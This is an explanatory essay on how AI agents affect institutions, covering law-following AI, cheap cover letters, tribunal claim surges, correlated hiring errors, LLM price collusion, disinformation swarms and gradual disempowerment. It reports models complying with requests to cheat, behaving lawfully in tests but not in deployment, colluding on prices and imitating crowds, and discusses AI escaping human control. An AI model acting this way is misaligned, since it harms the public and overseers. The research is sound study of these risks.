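In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose giving agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. They would also exclude agents from some government jobs unless tests showed that they rigorously followed the law, and they want agents tested before receiving any government power. Agents may not refuse improper requests. When asked to cheat as much as possible in experiments by Köbis and colleagues, AI models complied in most cases.

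Governments could instead ban agents from such work. O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule this out, but they doubt it would be best in general. Citizens would lose any improvement in services, and officials might need agents to supervise powerful AI in private companies. A country that refused to use agents could also come under pressure from rivals that did.

Critics have objected to almost every part of the proposal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines its legal foundations and technical feasibility. One difficulty is that an agent may behave lawfully in a test but unlawfully once deployed. A ruler could also try 1,000 wordings of the same unlawful order until an agent complied, whereas a human official would remember the first attempt and might report it.

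*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises other objections that more than 40 scholars discussed in Cambridge in August 2025. An agent that obeyed every law would enforce some rules more strictly than legislators ever expected. If it refused too often, people would lose useful help, and an autonomous weapon that wrongly refused to attack a lawful target could endanger the soldiers who relied on it. Giving legal duties to the agent might also draw attention away from the company that built it. Still, few participants disputed that the threat of being sued would restrain a government's AI agents less than its human ones, so the case for building restraint into AI agents is stronger for governments than for companies.

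Someone must also decide whether the agent follows the literal words of the law or the legislature's purpose when the two conflict. If the government decides, it can pick the reading that permits what it wants to do, while leaving the decision to the vendor gives a private company influence over what a state may do. Alternatively, the agent could predict what a court would decide.

The two welfare scandals show that the outcome would depend on how an agent determines what the law requires. Robodebt contravened a published statute, so an agent that checked its orders against the law might have refused to raise the debts, unless the department had told it to accept the government's view that the scheme was legal. In the Netherlands, an agent that predicted court rulings would have continued to demand the whole allowance back until October 2019, because the highest administrative court supported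 the tax authority until then.

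## Why do many agents together have effects that one agent does not?

Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people because one department applied one faulty rule to all of them. Agents that work for many people and firms can also have widespread effects, even if each does a reasonable job for its own principal. Together they can send an institution more applications than its staff can read, or make the same mistake at every firm that uses them. They can respond to one another and settle on prices or habits that nobody chose.

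### When a good letter stops meaning much

Courts, recruiters, journals and open-source software projects all rely on the effort that a submission takes. Economists call such effort a costly signal, and it is informative only if suitable people need less of it than unsuitable ones. A web designer might need two minutes to write a letter explaining how she would repair a particular shop's website. Someone who has never built a website might need an hour to sound convincing, and would probably not bother. If AI writes a convincing letter for both in seconds, the letters no longer help the shop choose between them.

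Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs and write a letter explaining why they should get them. The data covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. An AI model scored the letters, mainly on how closely they addressed the job. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher helped an applicant as much as cutting their price by about $26, when the average bid was $149. By mid-2024, it helped only as much as a price cut of about $15.

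Meanwhile, the average score for how well letters were tailored had risen from 5.2 to 7.5 out of 18. In the earlier period, applicants who spent longer on a letter tailored it more, but among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less time. Applications per job rose from 29 to 63, but the researchers estimate that employers considered only about 17 of them, up from 12.

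To find out how this might affect hiring, Galdin and Silbert modelled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated it without cover letters. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, so they lost out when employers had little information except price. Wages fell by 5%. Employers gained slightly, because lower wages more than made up for weaker workers.

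The sharp rise in applications and the falling value of cover letters were observed in a real market, but the change in who gets hired comes from a simulation. The simulation assumes that letters are worthless, although employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. It also deliberately leaves out other effects of AI, such as helping weaker programmers do better work. On the actual platform, the job completion rate hardly changed.

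### An employment tribunal under strain

Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles disputes between workers and employers, changed its rules in 2026 after a surge in claims. Dynamic Business reported that annual claims had risen from just over 30,000 to 40,190 and then 44,075. The Nightly's *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims ‘placing strain’* reported that the Commission received almost as many in the first ten months of the next financial year.

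In *President’s statement*, the Commission's president, Hatcher (2026), inferred that AI was the main cause of the growth in claims. Dismissal claims used to rise and fall with the labour market, but stopped doing so at roughly the time chatbots became popular. Staff also found AI-generated language in many applications. Most of the growth came from traditional kinds of dispute. Unfair dismissal claims, for example, rose by 41%, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission president reveals perfect storm as AI funding cuts hit* (2026). This counts against another explanation, considered in HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?*, that claims grew because recent reforms gave the Commission more kinds of dispute to handle.

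According to HCAMag's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases*, a survey for the Commission found that about 40% of applicants had used generative AI. That fits Hatcher's inference fairly well. If claims rose from 100 to 170 and 40% of the later applicants used AI, 68 claims involved AI and 102 did not, which is about as many as before the rise. This does not prove the inference, since some of those 68 people would have claimed anyway.

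Hatcher also tried ChatGPT himself. He told it he had been dismissed and gave it a few facts. In under ten minutes it produced an application and a witness statement with what he called "a substantially-invented story", and suggested that he might receive $15,000 to $40,000.

Under the new rules, in force from 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document must disclose it, check the contents and state that they have done so. Witnesses must also declare that a statement is based on their own knowledge. Breaking the rules can have serious consequences, according to *Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026). The checks should reduce invented facts and case law, but may do less to reduce the number of claims. They take time, and a dishonest applicant can skip them and tick the box anyway unless somebody verifies the answer.

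arXiv, the largest site where researchers post papers before peer review, has taken stronger measures:

- Since January 2026, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to GeekWeek's *Coraz więcej artykułów naukowych to dzieło AI. Wydawcy wprowadzili nowe reguły*. This is hardest on newcomers without contacts.
- In May it announced a one-year ban for everyone named on a paper with clear evidence that nobody had checked the AI's output. ScienceAlert's *'AI Slop' Is Flooding Science Publishing* objects that this could punish dozens of co-authors for one person's invented reference.
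- It later limited how many papers each person may submit, as Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, reports. A limit also restricts honest researchers who write a lot.

Most of these submissions came from people who used AI to help them write, rather than from autonomous agents. An agent that also found the right form, filled it in and submitted it on time would remove most of the remaining effort.

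### Who gains when applying is cheap?

The effort of applying filtered out some weak claims, but it also kept out people who write badly, don't know the rules or are too distressed to fill in a form. Wolters Kluwer (2026), summarising the Commission's guidance, lists administrative, cognitive and emotional barriers that once made some applicants give up. Information Age's *AI floods Fair Work claims* quotes Hatcher himself as saying it was "a win in terms of access to justice" that a dismissed worker could learn within minutes that the tribunal existed and that she had 21 days to apply.

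Easier access to a tribunal may still be worthwhile if the success rate falls. Suppose a tribunal receives 30,000 claims one year, of which 40% are justified, and 50,000 the next, of which 30% are. The number of justified claims rises from 12,000 to 15,000. But employers must also answer 17,000 more unjustified ones, and if the tribunal has no more staff, people with strong cases wait longer. Some of the new applicants will also be worse off if a chatbot has given them false hope of compensation.

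After ChatGPT's release, workers who had never won a job on Freelancer.com sent 21% of the site's applications, up from 13% before. This suggests that it became easier for newcomers to apply, but they did not necessarily get more work, because the average application's chance of success fell by more than half.

A fee would quickly reduce the number of applications, but it would keep out poor applicants instead of those who struggle with forms. Institutions could instead ask for things AI cannot easily supply. A tribunal could request the dismissal letter and recent payslips at the start, and an employer could pay a few applicants to do a small piece of the job. Both would still have to read what they receive. The recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed used AI filters to cope with the volume, but this creates a different problem if many employers' filters make the same mistakes.

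### Ten employers and one mistake

Decisions are correlated when they err together because they come from the same or similar models. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people. Her chance of being rejected by all ten depends on how the employers' errors are related.

| How the ten employers screen | Rejected by none | Rejected by some | Rejected by all ten |
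|---|---|---|---|
| Ten systems with independent errors | 34.9% | 65.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Two systems with independent errors, five employers each | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| One shared system | 90% | 0% | 10% |

In every row, applicants receive one wrong rejection on average, so an auditor who examined each employer separately would find no difference. Most applicants do better with the shared system, because 90% of them are never wrongly rejected. But a person usually needs only one job, so one wrong rejection out of ten rarely matters much, while being wrongly rejected by all ten employers leaves her without work.

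Human recruiters don't make independent errors either. If they share a prejudice against older applicants or foreign names, they will keep rejecting the same people. AI screening makes matters worse only if its errors are more correlated or more frequent than theirs.

### When a more accurate algorithm makes hiring worse

Using the same algorithm can also harm employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or an algorithm's. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

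For example, suppose the three applicants would be worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter ranks the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (These figures use a standard model of ranking errors in which each pair of applicants in the wrong order makes a list less likely, by a factor of 0.5 for recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm.) The average value of a firm's hire is then:

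| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 61.8, although each would have got 62.1 if both had kept their recruiters. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the second name on the same list. When each uses its own recruiter, the second firm has a separate ranking, and its first choice is often still available.

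Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under two fairly natural conditions, some level of accuracy always produces this result, however good the recruiters are, but they did not show that the harm is large. In this example each firm loses less than 0.5%, and only if the algorithm ranks the best applicant first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. With a more accurate algorithm, both firms gain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which uses a different model of hiring, also suggests that the phenomenon poses no serious risk to overall welfare.

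### How often do models make the same mistake?

Employers could avoid a shared list by buying from different vendors, but this helps only if the vendors' models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

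*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. An agency that asked several models for a second opinion might mistake their agreement for evidence that the answer is correct.

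Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the problem, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest and would mislead people too. Kim and colleagues therefore also had 20 models rate 60 real résumés for 30 real jobs. They then simulated 20 firms with the same vacancy, each of which used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm. If each firm had chosen a quarter of applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none.

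Some of those 20% were rightly rejected. Twenty perfect recruiters would also all reject the same 75% of applicants. The simulation shows that using different models does not make firms' decisions independent, but it doesn't measure how many good applicants the firms overlook.

In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person, and applicants could choose between offers. Some results favoured sameness:

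- Applicants who found work got jobs they liked more when all firms used one model. The model's favourites received several offers, accepted one and left the others open.
- Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when firms shared a model, but raised it about sevenfold when they chose at random. A shared model thus reduces the reward for flooding employers with applications.
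- Firms hired the best applicants least often when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest models from several companies, even though these had more errors in common than a random selection did. Accuracy mattered more than variety.

Kim and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models are more accurate, so they may make fewer but more similar errors. Kim and colleagues also cite some field evidence of shared failures, a 2023 study by Toups and others that found homogeneous outcomes among machine-learning systems in use. That study did not concern hiring, and it is unclear how many real applicants are rejected everywhere for the same bad reason.

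Employers could reduce the harm by looking at different evidence, such as a work sample at one firm and an interview at another, instead of feeding the same résumé to different models. They could also interview a random sample of the applicants they reject. If each of the ten employers in the earlier example interviewed one in ten, 65% of the people the shared system had wrongly excluded would get at least one interview, but the employers would also interview many unsuitable people. An auditor would need data from several employers to find the excluded applicants.

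### Habits that no single agent has

In the hiring simulations, the models never communicated with one another. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) examined what happens when agents interact directly. Groups of agents played a naming game in pairs. Both agents chose a name from the same list and scored points if they matched. Each remembered only its own recent rounds and had no information about the rest of the group. Even so, whole groups came to use a single name. A match makes both agents more likely to choose that name again, so a name with a small early lead keeps gaining.

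Groups also favoured particular names when the individual agents showed no preference. This can happen if, for example, agents initially choose A and B equally often but give up B sooner when it fails to match. A test of their first choices would show no bias, yet over many rounds most groups would settle on A. A vendor that checks its agents for bias one at a time could therefore miss a bias that appears when thousands of them work together.

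A small number of agents that always used a different name could make the whole group switch to it. Earlier experiments had found similar tipping points among people.

Critics argued that the models might have recalled the game from their training data, since researchers have written about it for years. Ashery and colleagues defended their interpretation in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) but agreed that more work is needed. Agents that reached a convention by recalling it would still all follow it, so the objection matters most for predicting what agents will do in a situation that nobody has written about.

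This evidence comes from a laboratory game. Shared conventions are often useful. If the purchasing agents of many firms settled on payment within 30 days, negotiations would be quicker. But this would be a problem if small suppliers needed the money within ten days and no person had chosen the longer term. Testing agents in groups before using them would help reveal such conventions, and firms could fix the terms they care about in advance.

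### High prices without an agreement

Agents that set prices can harm customers without any plan to do so. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes simulated markets in which AI models set prices for competing firms. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Later versions of the paper extended the result to auctions.

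Two sellers can keep prices high without communicating. Suppose each earns $100 a day if both charge a high price and $60 if both charge a low one. A seller who cuts her price alone earns $150 that day, but then her rival matches the cut. She gains $50 once and then earns $40 less every day, so by the second day of the price war she is worse off than if she had kept her price high. If both sellers expect this, neither cuts the price. Fish and colleagues found that avoiding price wars was part of the reason for the high prices in their experiments.

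Phrases in the instructions that seemed harmless also substantially changed how far prices rose, so a shopkeeper could raise her customers' prices without realising it. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market between themselves. Simpler programs can also learn by trial and error to keep prices high, as they did in earlier work by Calvano and others described in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026).

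All of these markets were simulated, so they show that agents can keep prices high, but not that shoppers are already paying more because of them. In a real market, a new competitor or a manager who wants to win customers with a sale may bring prices down. Firms and competition authorities could test pricing agents in a simulated market before allowing them into a real one. They should try many versions of the instructions, because an agent that is harmless under one wording may not be under another. Hiding rivals' past prices from an agent would make it harder for the agent to punish a price cut, but also to match one.

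### Crowds of invented people

Someone could also deliberately coordinate agents to influence the public. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns of groups of agents that work together while imitating how people behave in society. A reader may ignore one stranger's opinion of a local election but take it more seriously if it seems to come from 30 unconnected neighbours. Older automated accounts were often recognisable because they repeated the same message, but agents can give each invented neighbour a different voice and change tactics when one fails.

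Researchers have demonstrated several of the necessary abilities separately. AI can out-argue skilled people in a single conversation, though most of the effect faded within months. Schroeder and colleagues cite evidence that AI can increase the output of propaganda without making it less credible, and can write falsehoods that people rate as more human-like than those written by humans. In the naming game, a committed minority changed what the group did, but every member of the group was an AI agent.

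None of this shows that a swarm has changed public opinion or an election. Schroeder and colleagues write that the ultimate impact is "not predetermined". *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which discusses influence operations in Mali and Ethiopia, calls swarms a plausible near-future development and describes their full capabilities as "emerging rather than entrenched".

Finding a swarm would not show how much it influenced people, because 1,000 fake accounts might mostly talk to one another. To measure that, researchers would need to compare people who saw the messages with similar people who did not. A successful swarm would also be hard to detect, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* suggests looking for accounts that persist, coordinate, adapt and divide up tasks.

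The same paper recommends systems that record where content came from, more open moderation by platforms, support for local media and regional monitoring. These measures would make manipulation harder without requiring everyone to prove who they are. Identity checks might remove more fake accounts, but they could also silence people who can't safely criticise their government under their own names.

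## Could these shifts end in a lasting loss of human control over institutions?

A court eventually ruled Robodebt unlawful, and an employer can replace a hiring system that rejects good applicants. Such remedies work only while people have enough influence to use them. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people will lose this influence step by step as AI takes over their roles in society's institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the loss could become permanent and might even end in human extinction.

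### The argument step by step

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people, however imperfectly, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, choosing what to buy, going on strike or refusing orders. Institutions also need human labour and thought, so they have to keep people fed, educated and fairly willing to cooperate. The researchers think most people underestimate how much this need matters because no society has ever been without it.

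They then argue that AI could replace much of this labour and thought, which would weaken people's deliberate influence too. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A barista can buy things because somebody pays her to make coffee. If a machine takes her job, she loses her wages, her power to strike and much of her say over what the economy produces. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work, but AI might eventually do the complex work as well.

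Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems that write and recommend material could keep spreading such an ideology. Kulveit and colleagues describe an early and mostly harmless example, "Sydney", a moody personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about Sydney became training data for later models, and users could get other companies' models to behave like Sydney with a few lines of text.

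Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The historian Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that this need helped make states more responsive to their people. A government that was funded by taxes from AI companies and used AI systems as clerks and police would lose much less by ignoring its citizens.

Losing human control over the economy, culture or the state could also weaken control over the others. Tobacco companies spent money for decades to influence both laws and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same. A remedy in one area may move the problem to another. If a government replaced lost wages with a monthly payment, it would prevent poverty, but the state would no longer depend on its people even though they relied on it for income.

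A lasting loss of control could happen even if no AI is hostile, each agent does exactly what its principal asked, and each decision to delegate is sensible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how small decisions, each of which saves time or money, could add up until switching the systems off would destroy people's livelihoods. This could happen without a sudden jump in capability, because each modest improvement could make it worthwhile to replace a few more people.

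### Losing influence and losing everything

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may live well but control a shrinking share of what happens. Suppose consumers spend 70 in an economy of 100. If their spending doubles to 140 while the economy grows to 1,000, they are twice as rich, but their share falls from 70% to 14%. The rest of the economy might go to building computers for purposes that no person chose.

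Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or protect basic freedoms. AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy, making it unaffordable to heat a home even though films and software cost almost nothing. Laws might become so complex that only AI could interpret them.

Someone who cares more about comfort than influence might accept relative disempowerment. But people who accept it could later lack the means to prevent absolute disempowerment.

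### Do states serve citizens because they need them?

The main evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments are funded largely by sources such as oil instead of taxes on their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments funded by taxes on AI would similarly lose their incentive to look after people. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is badly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on public services and jobs while allowing citizens little political power. These two countries are therefore better examples of relative than of absolute disempowerment.

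Norway also earns a lot from oil, but it was already a democracy with strong institutions when it found the oil, and it still is. Today's democracies could likewise keep their elections and courts after their tax base changes. But Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and run its ministries, so we can't tell from its history what a government would do if it needed almost nobody.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models that situation as a bargain between people and AI over one unit of resources. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive for people, so that a quarter of them would keep people as well off as before. An AI that cares nothing for people can leave them that quarter and use the other three-quarters with their help, or take everything and work alone. Sharing pays only if it produces less than 75% as much per unit of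 resources without people as with them. In general, both sides can gain only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x<sub>h</sub>)

Here θ is the AI's productivity without people as a fraction of its productivity with them, x<sub>h</sub> is the share that keeps people as well off as before, and x̄ is the share needed to sustain human workers and infrastructure. The condition depends on how much of its productivity the AI keeps without people, not on its overall capability.

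If the AI can manage perfectly well without people, θ is 1 and it no longer gains from sharing. In the example, it would then have reason to share only if people could deprive it of more than a quarter of its potential output, for instance through sabotage, or if it cared about their welfare.

Mohseni assumes that AI will become this independent and does not claim to prove it. New kinds of human work may keep appearing. He also cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that well-paid jobs could survive even if AI were better than people at everything, because the amount of AI is limited. Smith makes an exception for a world where it is profitable to divert energy from people to computing. Another writer, Barnett, points out that an AI with no need for people would also have less reason to harm them.

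### Would owners and voters keep control?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, doubts that obedient AI would disempower everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that the convincing versions of the disempowerment hypothesis either need AI that fails to do what people want or end with a few people in power. In his view, if wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people and will still decide which films to watch and which products to buy. Politicians will still have formal power, and they can ask truthful AI advisers to warn them if they are about to lose it.

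Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If an AI adviser shared a minister's aims and was better at achieving them, she might get more of what she wanted by following its advice, which would increase her effective control.

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that formal power can outlast real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but he no longer decides how to spend it. The monarchy shows that a title can become empty, but it is a poor example of rulers losing power unnoticed, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed.

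Wealth may not last either. In a 2025 essay cited by Kulveit and colleagues, Millidge points out that England's landed aristocrats entered the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. People who live entirely on investments also depend heavily on the state to protect their property. Someone whose labour is worth nothing would have no income after losing their savings, whereas a worker would still have wages.

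Voters could set limits before any of this happens. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes putting AI agents inside a new kind of company, suggests that voters could keep AI out of critical sectors or let these companies grow only if they had proved trustworthy. Voters could also require developers to train models in different ways, so that the models did not all share the same goals. These measures would work only while governments still responded to voters, so it would be safer to adopt them early.

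An agent that perfectly obeys one person may protect that person but can still harm others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) showed this in a simulation where an assistant served one person while a bystander shared the same space. The bystander lost influence in 96% of the generated settings when the assistant worked out its user's goal and pursued it, and in 27% when it tried to widen the user's options. The simulated worlds were simple grids, so these percentages are a poor guide to offices or governments.

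### Can regulation withstand competition?

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose to those that do not. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One grows by 10% a year, and the other, which pays people to review its agents' decisions, grows by 7%. After about 25 years, the first will be twice as large as the second. The second will have grown more than fivefold but will still have lost influence relative to its rival.

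A law that required both to pay for reviews would remove the difference, and 25 years is long enough to pass one. But a foreign rival might not have to comply, and companies have more reason to evade a rule that costs them more. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

Davidson is more hopeful because only a few countries and companies lead in AI. They deal with one another repeatedly, so each can punish a rival that breaks an agreement, and AI could help them negotiate. They would still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and some leaders might accept a loss of control they may not live to see in return for decades of wealth.

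Fear of falling behind can also push organisations to delegate to agents even when they gain little from it, as the recruiters interviewed by Surati and colleagues suggested. Better evidence about what agents achieve might reduce that pressure. If the advantage were large and real, no law could reduce the pressure.

### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička criticises the hypothesis as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He makes the same criticism of Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which many smaller AI harms build up until society collapses. He argues that both accounts describe changes that reinforce one another but leave out resistance to them.

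People respond to what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank does fail. Similarly, workers who blame AI for redundancies may demand restrictions even if bad management was the real cause.

Such beliefs can lead to organised action. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later destroyed threshing machines. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks today's displaced workers may organise better than earlier ones because many are highly skilled. But people whose living depends on AI would have reason to defend it. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".

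Institutions could also lead countries to different outcomes. An early choice can be hard to reverse, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks. Choices about how to train AI models, or whether to release them openly, could have equally lasting effects. The European Union and China have binding rules on AI, while the United States has relied mainly on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be uniform or global.

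His last mechanism is psychological. Some people may grow attached to AI companions and support wider use of AI. Others may feel that AI limits their freedom and resist it, a response psychologists call reactance.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point when the expectation of extremely powerful AI changes society enough to redirect the technology. This could happen before such AI exists, so a warning about disempowerment might help prevent it. He accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power, and that a gradual decline might continue for years before unrest interrupted it. He does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

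His criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They consider whether states, markets and culture could restrain one another, and they argue that AI-equipped security forces could make protest ineffective. But they say little about who would resist or when. Timing matters because a strike works only while an employer needs the strikers. Mohseni draws on theories of conflict in which a side that is losing power prefers to act while it still can. Serious resistance is therefore more likely early on, when it is also more likely to succeed. Early resistance can still fail, as it did for the Luddites.

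### Does slow change keep people in control?

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Such technologies can transform society, but they spread slowly because organisations need time to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic intervention.

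Slow change alone does not rebut Kulveit and colleagues, because they also expect disempowerment to be gradual. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly objects that a gradual impact does not show that AI is like earlier technologies. Whether institutions will still need people once AI has spread matters more than the speed of change.

In a note from September 2026, Narayanan predicted that people will still do the work between tasks, which is hard to define. He argued that AI can take over any task that someone can specify well enough. As an example, he noted that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but these companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He considers this human bottleneck essential for control. People need not check every task, provided they can step in at enough points in the process.

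Having the chance to step in is not enough, as Anthropic's experiment with a planted command showed. But being a bottleneck could protect people even if they are poor at checking agents' work. An employer that can't operate without its engineers has to consider their wishes, whether or not they read every line of code.

Narayanan has also recently set a clearer limit on his optimism. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI again. In his September note, he writes that people could lose control if this process were fully automated. He would rather regulate that full automation than limit computing power.

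He still rejects the idea that full automation is inevitable. Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that researchers could instead design AI to make teams of people more capable. Kulveit and colleagues would probably welcome this but ask whether companies that chose it could survive competition from fully automated rivals.

Narayanan's exception is now a practical concern. *Iron Makes Iron*, which an OpenAI employee wrote in a personal capacity, describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, studied Anthropic. METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics objected that Anthropic had withheld much of the data and that its spending on computing was growing even faster. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence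 explosion?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it.

METR's finding does not refute Narayanan, because research is not a closed loop while humans direct it, even if it moves faster. But faster research leaves less time to decide who may close the loop and under what conditions.

### A few people or nobody

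The rival view is that power passes to a small group of people rather than to machines. Those people could gain power without an AI-assisted coup, by owning the AI companies or running the government while everyone else's labour lost its value. The two outcomes might feel much the same to most citizens, but the two views differ on whether the people at the top would keep control.

| | Power passes to a few people | Nobody keeps control |
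|---|---|---|
| A president orders government agents to change a policy | The policy changes | The order has little effect, or rivals make the change too costly |
| AI companies make large profits | Their owners spend the money as they like | Owners are rich on paper, but most of the money goes into more AI |
| Citizens demand their influence back | Leaders resist because they benefit | Many leaders agree but can't bring it about |

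Davidson guesses that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He calls his notes very rough, so the figure mainly shows which outcomes worry him more. He also tries to make the best case for the opposite view. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs. Customers come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers, while people who insist on truthful AI lose ground. Nobody seizes power, but more and more resources go to activities that no person values.

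If a minister stops understanding what her department's agents do, her control does not automatically pass to the company that built them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that control is not always zero-sum, because several parties can lose it at once. A small elite could therefore take power from everyone else and later lose it too.

The present evidence fits the rival view better, because vendors, owners and officials can still change what agents do, as Anthropic did by changing its permission settings. But one would expect the same in the early stages of gradual disempowerment, so this evidence can't rule that hypothesis out.

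### What to watch

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of GDP, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much AI spends without supervision. A large and lasting fall in labour's share, for example from 60% to 30%, would support their claim that the economy is ceasing to need people. Trade or weaker unions could also lower it, so researchers would have to check whether it fell most in the industries that used the most AI. Rising wages would not refute the hypothesis, because in Kulveit and colleagues' own illustration wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

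Household spending would help to distinguish the two views. If labour's share halved but consumers still accounted for about 70% of the economy, people would be living on investments or public payments. That would favour the rival view if the money went to a few households, and count against both views if it were widely spread. If labour's share and consumers' share both fell for many years, the hypothesis would look much stronger.

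An organisation could measure how often people reverse its agents' decisions, though a falling rate might mean only that the agents had improved. Sharma and colleagues also stress that deferring to AI is not disempowering in itself. To find out whether staff were missing more errors, the organisation could plant known ones. If staff caught 60% of them one year and 20% a few years later, they would be losing control even if the agents made fewer mistakes overall. The organisation could also switch its agents off for a day each year and record how much work stopped. An increase over the years would show that withdrawing the agents' authority was becoming harder.

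Successful appeals are a sign of contestability, which means that people affected by a decision can in practice have it examined and changed. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that disempowerment becomes irreversible once people can no longer contest decisions. The paper offers no measurements, but its claim is a good reason to collect some.

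The success rate of appeals can mislead on its own, because it can stay the same while the number of corrected mistakes falls. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 claims, 200 people appeal and 90% of them win, so it corrects 180 mistakes. If only 50 people appeal the next year and 90% win again, it corrects 45, a quarter as many.

It also matters whether a successful appeal changes the rule for everybody else, as appeals against Robodebt debts failed to do. Researchers could measure how long an agency keeps using a faulty rule after the first successful appeal against it. If that delay shrank as agents took over more decisions, it would count against the hypothesis. A growing delay, even when ministers and judges wanted the rule changed, would be one of the clearest signs that humans were losing control.

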